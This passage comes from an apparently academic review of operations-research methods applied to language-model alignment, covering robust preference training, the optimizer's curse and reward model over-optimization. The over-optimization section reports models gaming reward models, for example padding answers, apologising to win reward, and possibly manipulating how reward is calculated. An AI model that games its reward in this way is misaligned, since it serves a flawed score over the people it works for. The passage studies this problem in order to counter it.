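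Mandal and colleagues instead allowed the mix of requests to change within a fixed radius, measured by total variation distance. They trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on one large preference dataset and tested them on others. On RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, training with a radius of 0.2 raised the Gemma version's average accuracy from 72.3% to 72.9%, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning, fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chats, and hardly changed on safety questions. Robust DPO did better, raising accuracy on another unfamiliar test, MT-Bench, from 61.1% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.4.

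Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the same idea within a single answer. They divide each answer into short passages and give more weight to those with a high loss. With a chi-squared set, the objective is the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The best versions improved on the method they started from by 4.4 points on a mathematics test with Llama3-8B and by 2.7 points on a programming test with Qwen3-8B, but took 16–17% more training time. On the programming test, ordinary training on example answers did just as well.

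None of these three methods identifies a worst-served group of people. Xu and colleagues mention two approaches from 2024 that come closer to doing so. One learns several reward functions for different parts of the population and trains the model to maximize the lowest of their rewards. The other applies group DRO to DPO and, like the original group DRO, requires a label for the group each preference came from.

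### Too much caution

A worst-case objective can put too much weight on bad data. Suppose 99 comparisons have a loss of 0.5 and one, which a worker labelled the wrong way round, has a loss of 5. With a KL set and τ at 1, the mislabelled comparison gets 90 times the weight of any other and nearly half of the total. Hashimoto and colleagues recognized this problem in 2018. Statisticians normally make a method robust by discarding outliers, while DRO gives them more weight. An attacker's false data can also look like data from a neglected minority.

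In *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) multiply each example's loss by an estimate of how closely the answers resemble those that people prefer, so examples with a high loss and a low estimate count for less. Adding this correction to DPO raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 72.9% to 75.4%, but that of Mistral-7B by only 0.6 points. One risk of the correction is that a classifier trained on majority preferences could treat a minority's preferences as noise.

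A more fundamental answer is to change what the worst case measures. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) minimize the worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy gets and the highest reward any policy could have got under the same reward function. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 2, and the scores may be wrong by a total of 2 points.

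- Standard DRO assumes that the error will lower the score of the answer the model gives most often. Its best policy gives each answer half the time, for a worst-case reward of 1.5. It ignores the fact that A has the higher score.
- Minimizing regret leads the model to give A 75% of the time. If A is really worth 5, the policy earns 4.25 instead of 5. If B is really worth 4, it earns 3.25 instead of 4. The regret is 0.75 either way, compared with up to 1.5 for the even split.

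Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy has a similar simple form for any number of answers, and turned it into a small bonus that a standard RLHF program can add to the reward. They scored the results with a reward model that wasn't used in training. The regret method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard algorithms. Standard DRO reached only 0.79, so in this test it was worse than no robustness at all. Like DoReMi's excess loss, regret compares a result with what was achievable and doesn't penalize a model for cases in which nothing could have done well.

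### How large should the set be?

A designer also has to choose the radius, and the results depend heavily on it. Mandal and colleagues' reward models did best at a radius of 0.2. Average accuracy fell to 61.0% at 0.4 and to 46.4%, no better than guessing, at 1.0. A total variation radius of 1 allows any distribution, so each training step can depend on the single worst example in the batch. The best radius for their robust DPO was 0.4 on one unfamiliar test and 0.8 on another. Picking the radius from results on the new distribution uses information that DRO was meant to work without.

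One rule from statistical theory is to shrink the radius as the amount of data grows. This makes sense for sampling error, but collecting more data from the old users doesn't reduce a change in who uses the system. Under certain assumptions, robust methods can match the error rate of ordinary DPO, which needs four times as much data to halve the error. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves this for several methods, including those of Xu and colleagues, whose earlier bound for robust DPO required 16 times as much data because of a weakness in the proof.

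Hashimoto and colleagues' rule is easier to defend, because "protect any group that makes up at least 10% of users" is a choice that people can discuss. Known groups remove the radius altogether, but someone still has to decide which groups count. Wang and colleagues let the size of the set change during training:

size = base + α × drift from the starting model.

Reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar answers, which is also the reason for the drift penalty in RLHF. This approach ties the amount of caution to something a developer can measure, although the base and α still need tuning.

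These rules only partly remove the arbitrariness, because the size of the set represents how much the future might differ from the past, and past data can't settle that. In the depot's fuel problem, an engineer could at least estimate how much bad roads raise consumption. A KL radius of 0.01 has no such everyday meaning, so it is hard for people outside the project to judge whether it is large enough.

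### Between borrowing and direct transfer

Sagawa and colleagues borrowed the formulation of group DRO, citing a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal and colleagues for the objective and adapting an algorithm from the optimization literature. DoReMi in turn borrows from Sagawa and colleagues. The work on unknown groups came more directly from operations research, because one of its four authors, Hongseok Namkoong, was in Stanford's department of management science and engineering and had already published on DRO.

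Some of the research on language models comes directly from operations research. The regret method came from three researchers who each listed a department of operations research or management science among their affiliations. Ioannis Paschalidis, who co-wrote the work on passages within answers, had earlier co-written a survey of distributionally robust learning. Mandal and colleagues are computer scientists, but their program passes a small optimization problem to a standard solver for every batch of data. Xu and colleagues borrowed their formulation from optimization.

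The robust preference methods are still experimental. Published tests have used models with at most 8 billion parameters and have mainly measured reasoning, programming and general quality. There is little evidence so far that the methods make a model less harmful.

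## The optimizer's curse and over-optimized reward models

Even when the data don't change, the option with the highest estimated value is more likely than the others to be overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in *Management Science* in 2006. It affects any process that picks the best-looking of many options, including training a language model to score well on a reward model.

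### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose analysts estimate the values of several projects, and each estimate V is unbiased, so on average it equals the project's true value μ. Call the project with the highest estimate "chosen" and the one with the highest true value "best". Then

V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best).

The first step holds because no project is worth more than the best one, and the second because no estimate is higher than the chosen project's. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side, which is the disappointment, averages zero or more. This proof comes from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), which also reprints Smith and Winkler's main examples.

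In the simplest example, every option is worth 0 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution. The average disappointment is 0 with one option, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. It grows slowly, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n) for n options, which is 3.03 for a hundred.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the analysts pick the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 article gave 0.22 for this case, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced that figure after a consultant found an error in the simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same estimate of the oil in the ground, a mistake in that estimate affects all the plans and gives none of them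 much of an advantage.

### Shrinking the estimates

If the estimates are equally reliable and the analysts know nothing else about the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the curse only makes the forecast of its value too optimistic. But when some estimates are noisier than others, the analysts can also choose a worse option. In an example from *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, five actions are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. About 90% of the time, one of the losing actions has the highest estimate.

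Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the analysts expected before they did the analysis. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted estimate is

prior mean + s × (estimate − prior mean),

where s is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Say experience suggests that such actions are worth $0 on average, with a standard deviation of $10. An estimate of $12 from the reliable group shrinks to $11.50, while an estimate of $96 from the noisy group shrinks to about $1. The reliable action now wins. If the prior is right, the adjusted estimates don't disappoint on average, even after the analysts choose the highest.

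Statisticians use the same technique. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, discusses a similar Bayesian analysis that its author published a year after Smith and Winkler, and says the analysis has been cited three times in 20 years.

The weak point is the prior. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from, and Yudkowsky adds that a wide search will also find any mistakes in the prior. A company comparing ten projects can probably manage with a rough prior based on past results, but the objection is more serious for a language model, which can write an astronomical number of different answers.

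### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's measurements

In RLHF, the options are possible answers and the reward model's scores are the estimates. The parallel is closest in best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning doesn't list the options, but it also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while the answers' true quality falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

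Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first systematic measurement of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

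They measured the amount of optimization by the drift from the starting model, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score closely followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β the later losses. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality under best-of-n sampling would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per request. Quality would return to its starting level when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

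Larger proxies did better, and β fell smoothly with size. Proxies of every size were little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked after almost the same amount of drift.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model ranked "A sponge" best of 10 answers and a description of a tornado best of 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the sponge to 0.90 for the tornado, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The proxy's best of 30,000, an answer about potholes, got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Single questions don't follow the average curve, and the gold model is clearly an imperfect substitute for people.

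### Later evidence

Over-optimization also affects methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe case of over-optimization in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were also 86 words longer, with more citations and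 legal jargon. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologized more and more, and training collapsed.

The curse also applies when an AI system tests changes to itself and keeps those that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes the system worse by one point, measured by a test whose error has a standard deviation of one point. The harmful change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, it appears to help by about half a point on average, so the test overstates its effect by about 1.5 points.

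### What the curse leaves unexplained

Gao and colleagues considered the case where a proxy score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expected quality is then the same shrunken estimate as in Smith and Winkler's remedy, which always rises with the score, but more slowly. This kind of noise can therefore explain why quality falls short of the score, but not why quality eventually declines.

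They blame the decline mainly on extremal Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional Goodhart, which is the selection of noise, from extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that length is always good. The language model then writes answers far longer than any in the data. Wang and colleagues point out that optimization itself changes which answers the reward model has to score.

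Tests done before optimization can miss such a flaw. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes three possible answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The language model initially gives the worst answer only 2% of the time, but the reward model scores that answer highest because of an irrelevant feature. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look reliable when tested on typical output. Strong optimization would still move the language model towards the worst answer.

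Rare but very large errors in the reward model are another problem. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in 100 million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1 million. A trained model that gives this answer once in 100,000 times gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is less than 0.0001, so the usual penalty on this divergence has almost no effect. Nearly all its other answers are the same as before, so their quality hasn't improved.

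Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, reward can grow without limit while drift stays near zero and quality stays at its starting level. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, a weak enough penalty on drift lets quality rise to any level.

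Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score. If the model had used the best text they found in 1% of its answers, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, while causing a very large drift. They suspect that quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors weren't independent of quality, so the answers that the proxy overrated most also had features that the gold model scored low. On this evidence, systematic flaws are a more pressing problem than heavy tails.

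But quality doesn't always decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. It also cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality could rise steadily, rise then fall, fall immediately, or fall then recover, depending on the conditions.

In a more deliberate form of the problem, a model works out how its reward is calculated and manipulates it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

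### Several reward models instead of one

One remedy is to lower the score of any answer whose quality is uncertain. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ only in their random starting points. Suppose five reward models each give answer A a score of 2, while answer B gets 1 from four of them and 7 from the fifth. B has the higher average, 2.2, but a program that ranks answers by their lowest score picks A, because B's lowest score is 1. This is robust optimization with the five reward models as the uncertainty set. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the variance of an answer's scores from their average, and it also picks A if the multiple is 0.5.

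Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules with five reward models in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. In one version, they gave 25% of the training comparisons the wrong label to imitate disagreement between people. Neither rule led to over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 answers per request. Final quality was about 30% higher than with single reward models, and about 75% higher when some labels were wrong. Simple averaging also avoided over-optimization, except when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty on drift to prevent over-optimization.

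Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. They used human preference data and built more varied ensembles by training each reward model from scratch, including the first stage on general text. On a summarization task, a larger reward model scored the output chosen with a varied ensemble higher than the starting model's output in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training and 85.3% for single models. Ranking outputs by their lowest score from any ensemble member generally did worse than the other rules for combining scores.

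Even the varied ensembles had flaws that all their members shared. A chat assistant trained with one of these ensembles used lists in about half of its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. An uncertainty set of five reward models can't protect against an error that all five make. Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to practice because they used real preferences and looked for specific failures.

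Running several large reward models also takes a lot of memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less of both, such as one network with several outputs. But reward models that share most of their weights are likely to make mostly the same mistakes.

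### Stopping early

Developers can also optimize less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on drift had the same effect as ending training early. It limited how far the model drifted, but for a given amount of drift the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimization with a single reward model, and that weight noticeably reduced quality. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of quality.

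It is hard to know when to stop optimizing, because the proxy score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Developers need new human judgements to detect the peak, and they can use the same judgements to retrain the reward model. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing a total drift of d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × ln k to the final quality. With β at 0.2 and d at 10, four rounds would add 2.8. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first was at the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time.

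### Good enough instead of best

In the 1950s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Ben-Haim turns this into a method for dealing with the optimizer's curse. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it:

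tolerance = (estimate − minimum) ÷ typical error.

With a minimum of $5, the $12 estimate with a typical error of $2 has a tolerance of 3.5, and the $96 estimate with a typical error of $100 has a tolerance of 0.91, so the decision-maker can choose the reliable action without a prior. With a minimum of $50, only the noisy action has any chance of reaching the minimum, so the choice depends on how much the decision-maker needs.

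The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a related method, the quantilizer, in 2016. It ranks the answers that the starting model might give and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1%, for example, the model could write 1,000 answers, and a program could return a random one of the ten with the highest scores. No answer would then be more than 100 times as likely as before. If the starting model produces a disastrous answer once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer produces it at most once in 100 times, however badly the reward model overrates it. A program that always returned the highest-scoring possible answer might return the disastrous one every time.

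Best-of-100 sampling offers the same protection, since it also can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's paper but didn't test quantilizers. Their best-of-n results still support the idea indirectly, because moderate selection improved quality and extreme selection reduced it.

Satisficing works only if the standard is modest. Kwa and colleagues also studied a satisficer that picks at random from all answers above a threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to the starting model's level. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* objects that mild optimization reduces the bias behind the optimizer's curse but does not remove it. That is true, but a quantilizer at least puts a known limit on the damage. This limit is useful only if the starting model rarely does serious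 harm, and allowing 100 times the starting model's rate may be too much for the worst harms.

### A traceable idea with few citations

Smith and Winkler's article reached alignment researchers early. Luke Muehlhauser summarized it in 2011 in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment. Yudkowsky later combined the curse with Goodhart's law and credited decision analysis, the branch of OR that the article belongs to. Scott Garrabrant built on Yudkowsky's idea in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017), which became the taxonomy he published with David Manheim. Their paper doesn't cite Smith and Winkler. Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy, but neither they nor Kwa and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues cite any decision analysis.

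Yudkowsky's concept is a borrowed formulation. The measurements by Gao and colleagues are closer to parallel development. They got the idea that selection favours noise from OR through a chain of references, but that idea is also standard statistics, and their curves came from experiments. Coste and colleagues cite two optimization textbooks for ranking answers by their lowest score, so their method is also a borrowed formulation, though a slight one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* is a clearer case because it cites Smith and Winkler directly and uses their result. The only direct transfer here is the regret method that Wang and colleagues designed to counter over-optimization. Alignment researchers mostly discovered and studied over-optimization in RLHF without help from OR.

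## What the cases share and why the methods spread slowly

None of the six ideas has become a standard part of how leading developers make language models behave as intended, at least in the form OR researchers gave it. The dates below are for early, clear examples, and there may be earlier ones.

| Idea | Early OR work | Neural networks | Language models | Contribution | Published use by leading developers |
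|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimization | 1973 | 2015 | By 2020 | Borrowed formulation | Training on attacks that testers find, with no stated uncertainty set |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1950s | 2017 | 2026, a related method on single attention heads | Direct transfer | None known |
| Constrained Markov decision processes | 1960s | 2017 | 2023 | Borrowed formulation | Experiments |
| Fairness constraints | 2011, price of fairness | 2016, for any classifier | No notable use | Borrowed tools; price of fairness in parallel | Tests for bias, with no set limit |
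| Distributionally robust optimization | 1958 | 2019 | 2018, a simple autocomplete system | Borrowed formulation, some direct transfer | Experiments, mainly on choosing training text |
| Optimizer's curse | 2006 | 2022 | 2022 | Mostly parallel development | Penalties on drift and new human comparisons |

The last column covers only what developers have made public. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied generative AI papers from five companies and six universities and found signs that publication declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Developers may therefore use some of these methods without saying so.

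### Fast borrowing, slow adoption

Researchers borrowed from OR quickly once a suitable problem existed. Soyster's note on robust optimization came 42 years before Shaham and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, but that gap overstates the delay because the problem was new. Researchers reported adversarial examples in 2013, and two years later Shaham and colleagues had a formulation from robust optimization. OpenAI described InstructGPT in 2022, and by 2023 Dai and colleagues had added a constraint on harm to the same kind of training.

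Developers have been much slower to adopt these methods. Three years after Safe RLHF, Meta's 2024 experiment is still the clearest published test of explicit constraints by a leading developer.

The ideas may have reached developers under other names, since the two fields use different terms for some of the same ideas. Machine learning researchers call OR's shadow price a penalty weight, and alignment researchers usually discuss the optimizer's curse as over-optimization or Goodhart's law. Similarly, at a 2022 workshop, Kush Varshney of IBM asked why people talk about trustworthy machine learning but not trustworthy OR. According to the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out*, he wondered whether OR practitioners pursue the same goal under headings such as robustness and sensitivity analysis.

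However, a renamed method should still do the same job. Developers often set the drift penalty in RLHF without deciding how much drift to allow, and a weighted safety reward likewise sets no limit on harm. These penalties lack the constraints that OR would have contributed, so they should not be counted as OR under another name. Lost attribution better explains the case of the optimizer's curse, because developers do act on the problem that Smith and Winkler described, mostly without knowing their article.

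Citation studies give some indirect support to the idea that AI researchers overlook work from other fields. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that papers on reward models mostly cited one another and drew heavily on machine learning venues. They rarely cited work on evaluation metrics, which also score the output of language models. Researchers who overlook such closely related work could easily overlook OR. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined about 77,000 papers on natural language processing and their 3.1 million citations. Its index of how widely papers cite other fields fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) suggests that machine learning takes much of its knowledge from outside disciplines such as statistics, so AI's subfields aren't all equally closed.

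A count of citations from alignment papers to OR journals would be a more direct measure, but none of these studies includes one. Such a count would still miss much of the influence in the six cases, because that influence often came through books, such as Altman's and Rockafellar's.

### Five explanations

People who regret the slow adoption tend to blame the separation between the fields, while sceptics blame the methods. The table gives subjective ratings of how well each of five explanations fits each case.

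| Idea | Too costly for large models | No formal statement of the goal | Guarantee rests on a learned model | Cheaper substitutes | Separate communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust optimization | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Mixed-integer programming | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Constrained Markov decision processes | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |
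| Fairness constraints | Weak | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Distributionally robust optimization | Weak | Partial | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Optimizer's curse | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial |

Heavy computation explains the slow spread of mixed-integer programming better than that of the other methods. Even Ataei's related method took minutes to bound one attention head on a very short text, and current models process texts thousands of times longer. Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation, but developers could still use it in the later stages of training, which take far less computation than the first.

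Most of the other methods add little computation. Group DRO barely lengthens training, the fairness adjustment by Hardt and colleagues is a tiny linear program, and an adjustable multiplier can reduce the number of training runs. Smith and Winkler's correction takes a line of arithmetic, although an ensemble of reward models needs more computation.

### Goals that nobody can write down

OR methods start from a written objective and constraints. Engineers had these for aircraft and power grids, but nobody has a formula for harmful text or a definition of which rewordings of a question should leave the answer unchanged. Most chatbot conversations also lack the decisions and known groups that a fairness constraint needs.

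Researchers' use of constraints on language models supports this explanation. They have constrained properties that a program can check, such as the length of an answer, even when nobody's safety was at stake.

Distributionally robust optimization requires less of a designer, who only has to name some groups or choose a radius. Constrained Markov decision processes seem to need a definition of harm, but Dai and colleagues used a learned cost model instead. This made the method usable but weakened its guarantee, because two such models can disagree about most answers in the same set.

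When the scores are that unreliable, meeting the limit exactly matters less, so the constraint loses much of its usual advantage over a rough penalty. This can't be the whole reason developers preferred weighted rewards, though, because those also rely on learned scores.

### Substitutes that worked well enough

In most cases, developers had a simpler method that solved enough of the problem. They used refusal training instead of an uncertainty set, and a few added instructions instead of a fairness constraint. A well-chosen fixed penalty came fairly close to matching an adjustable one, and balancing the data usually worked as well as group DRO. Stopping training early limits over-optimization, even without a theory of what causes it.

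Testing is the usual substitute for a proof, but it isn't a close one, because attacks such as PGD miss some counterexamples.

Whether a substitute works well enough also depends on what researchers measure. Adversarial training and group DRO both lower average accuracy, so they appear to make models worse on a benchmark that reports only averages. Their benefit is visible only when researchers also report worst-case performance.

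Alignment researchers may not often report worst-case results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI research rewards good average performance, while alignment research has to limit rare disasters. In a pilot study, he checked ten alignment papers for worst-case or adversarial results. The three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness had them, but the four on RLHF and the two on interpretability did not.

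This evidence is thin because Navaie coded the papers alone and there were only ten, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 17% to 69%. The division by topic also follows partly from how the topics are defined, since papers on red-teaming are about attacks. He plans to code at least 30 papers with a second reader. If the pattern holds, a robust version of RLHF will be judged mainly on tests that don't measure robustness.

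### Journals, conferences and grant panels

INFORMS has tried to bring the fields closer together. From 2021 to 2024 it held three workshops with the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group (ACM SIGAI) and the Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computer scientists plan research. More than 60 researchers attended the first, which was online.

*Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Kulkarni, Brero and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants described mostly institutional barriers. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which encourage quick results and steady improvement. OR researchers publish in journals, which favor fewer, more complete papers. A university may not give its staff full credit for work published in the other field's venues. Funding agencies send each proposal to either an AI panel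 or an OR panel, which puts joint projects at a disadvantage. The fields also use different words for similar methods, and each has its own benchmarks, such as the MIPLIB collection of mixed-integer programs.

According to the 2022 workshop, OR problems usually come from clients, so the lessons can be too specific, while AI challenge problems are often so simplified that the lessons are too abstract. OR researchers also tend to advise human decision-makers, whereas AI researchers often want a machine to act by itself.

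As one remedy, the organizers held a summer school for doctoral students in Maryland in 2024. Lecturers from both fields taught reinforcement learning and fairness, including Vivek Farias, who had helped define the price of fairness. Students liked it, but its effect on later research is unknown. INFORMS also signed an agreement with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which led to a joint programme at AAAI's conference in February 2025. Kulkarni and colleagues also recommend grants that require lead researchers from both fields, joint supervision of doctoral students and shared benchmarks. They cite as a model the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, where authors can publish just an abstract and submit the full paper to a journal.

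These reports are good evidence of what frustrates people who want to work across the two fields, but weaker evidence about alignment. The participants were invited to events meant to encourage collaboration, and they discussed AI in general. Their main challenge problems included the opioid epidemic, supply chains and scarce hospital data. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that OR could help make generative AI safe and align it with human values, but their examples concern policy, contracts for training data and ways to combine several models. They say little about training one model to behave well. OR researchers may have contributed little to alignment partly because they were working on other things.

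Some people at two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, knew about constrained Markov decision processes, so ignorance does not explain why both companies published simpler methods. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's Safety Gym paper and now runs Anthropic, where researchers still trained a single reward model in 2022.

Shared benchmarks haven't been enough to spread the methods either. Verification tools have improved greatly during years of annual competitions without entering mainstream alignment work. But US lenders began searching for fairer credit models despite the academic barriers, because they had a legal reason to. Demand from users seems to have mattered more than contact between researchers.

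Separation between the fields is a somewhat better explanation in the case of the optimizer's curse, since the main studies of over-optimization didn't cite Smith and Winkler. But reading their article would probably have changed little, because its remedy corrects for random error, not systematic flaws in a reward model.

### Was fairness research cut off from safety?

A different division, between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers, might have held back fairness constraints. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures that division through co-authorship, but OR isn't one of the fields it compares.

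Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched both safety and ethics keywords. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people from the same camp. Given the size of each camp, the figure would have been about 50% if specialists had chosen partners without regard to field.

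The division is real, but the headline figure exaggerates it. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations within their own camp, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. These percentages produce exactly 83.1% overall if every author belongs to one camp or the other. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both lists in their work. The calculation must have either left these people out or assigned them to one camp, and they are the most likely to carry ideas between the two.

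The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, not from the division between safety and ethics. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, which is a better sign of separation because the figure rose to 21.5% after shuffling.

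Jha and colleagues cite the study as evidence about citations, but the study didn't count citations. People can use a method without co-writing a paper with its inventors, and some fairness methods reached safety research this way. For example, Chittepu and colleagues took their safety test from Seldonian algorithms, which can enforce fairness limits just as well.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Its coding rules count an ethics paper that studies RLHF as barely engaging with safety unless it discusses the safety field's positions. That is a reasonable way to measure debate between the fields, but researchers can adopt another field's methods without any debate.

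Company priorities are probably a more important reason why fairness constraints stalled. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers and found that company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities. They also observe that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be trained before release, and less as a statistical pattern in how a product treats people. Fairness constraints apply only to bias in the statistical sense. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model sorted the papers into topics. Still, the change of emphasis helps explain why developers test for bias without setting a limit on the gap between groups.

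### Good reasons to pass the methods over

Alignment researchers could reply that they knew enough about these methods and had more valuable work to do. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. They rated each area from 1 to 5 for importance (how far success would reduce the risk of severe harm) and for tractability (how much $10 million would achieve in two years). Each area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings.

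Of the 76 areas with enough ratings, formal verification came 54th with a score of 11.8. Resistance to small changes in the input came 65th, and applications of control theory came 72nd. The study of optimization algorithms' loss landscapes came last. Practical evaluation did better than theory throughout, and the highest scores went to forecasting new abilities, testing for dangerous ones and monitoring AI agents.

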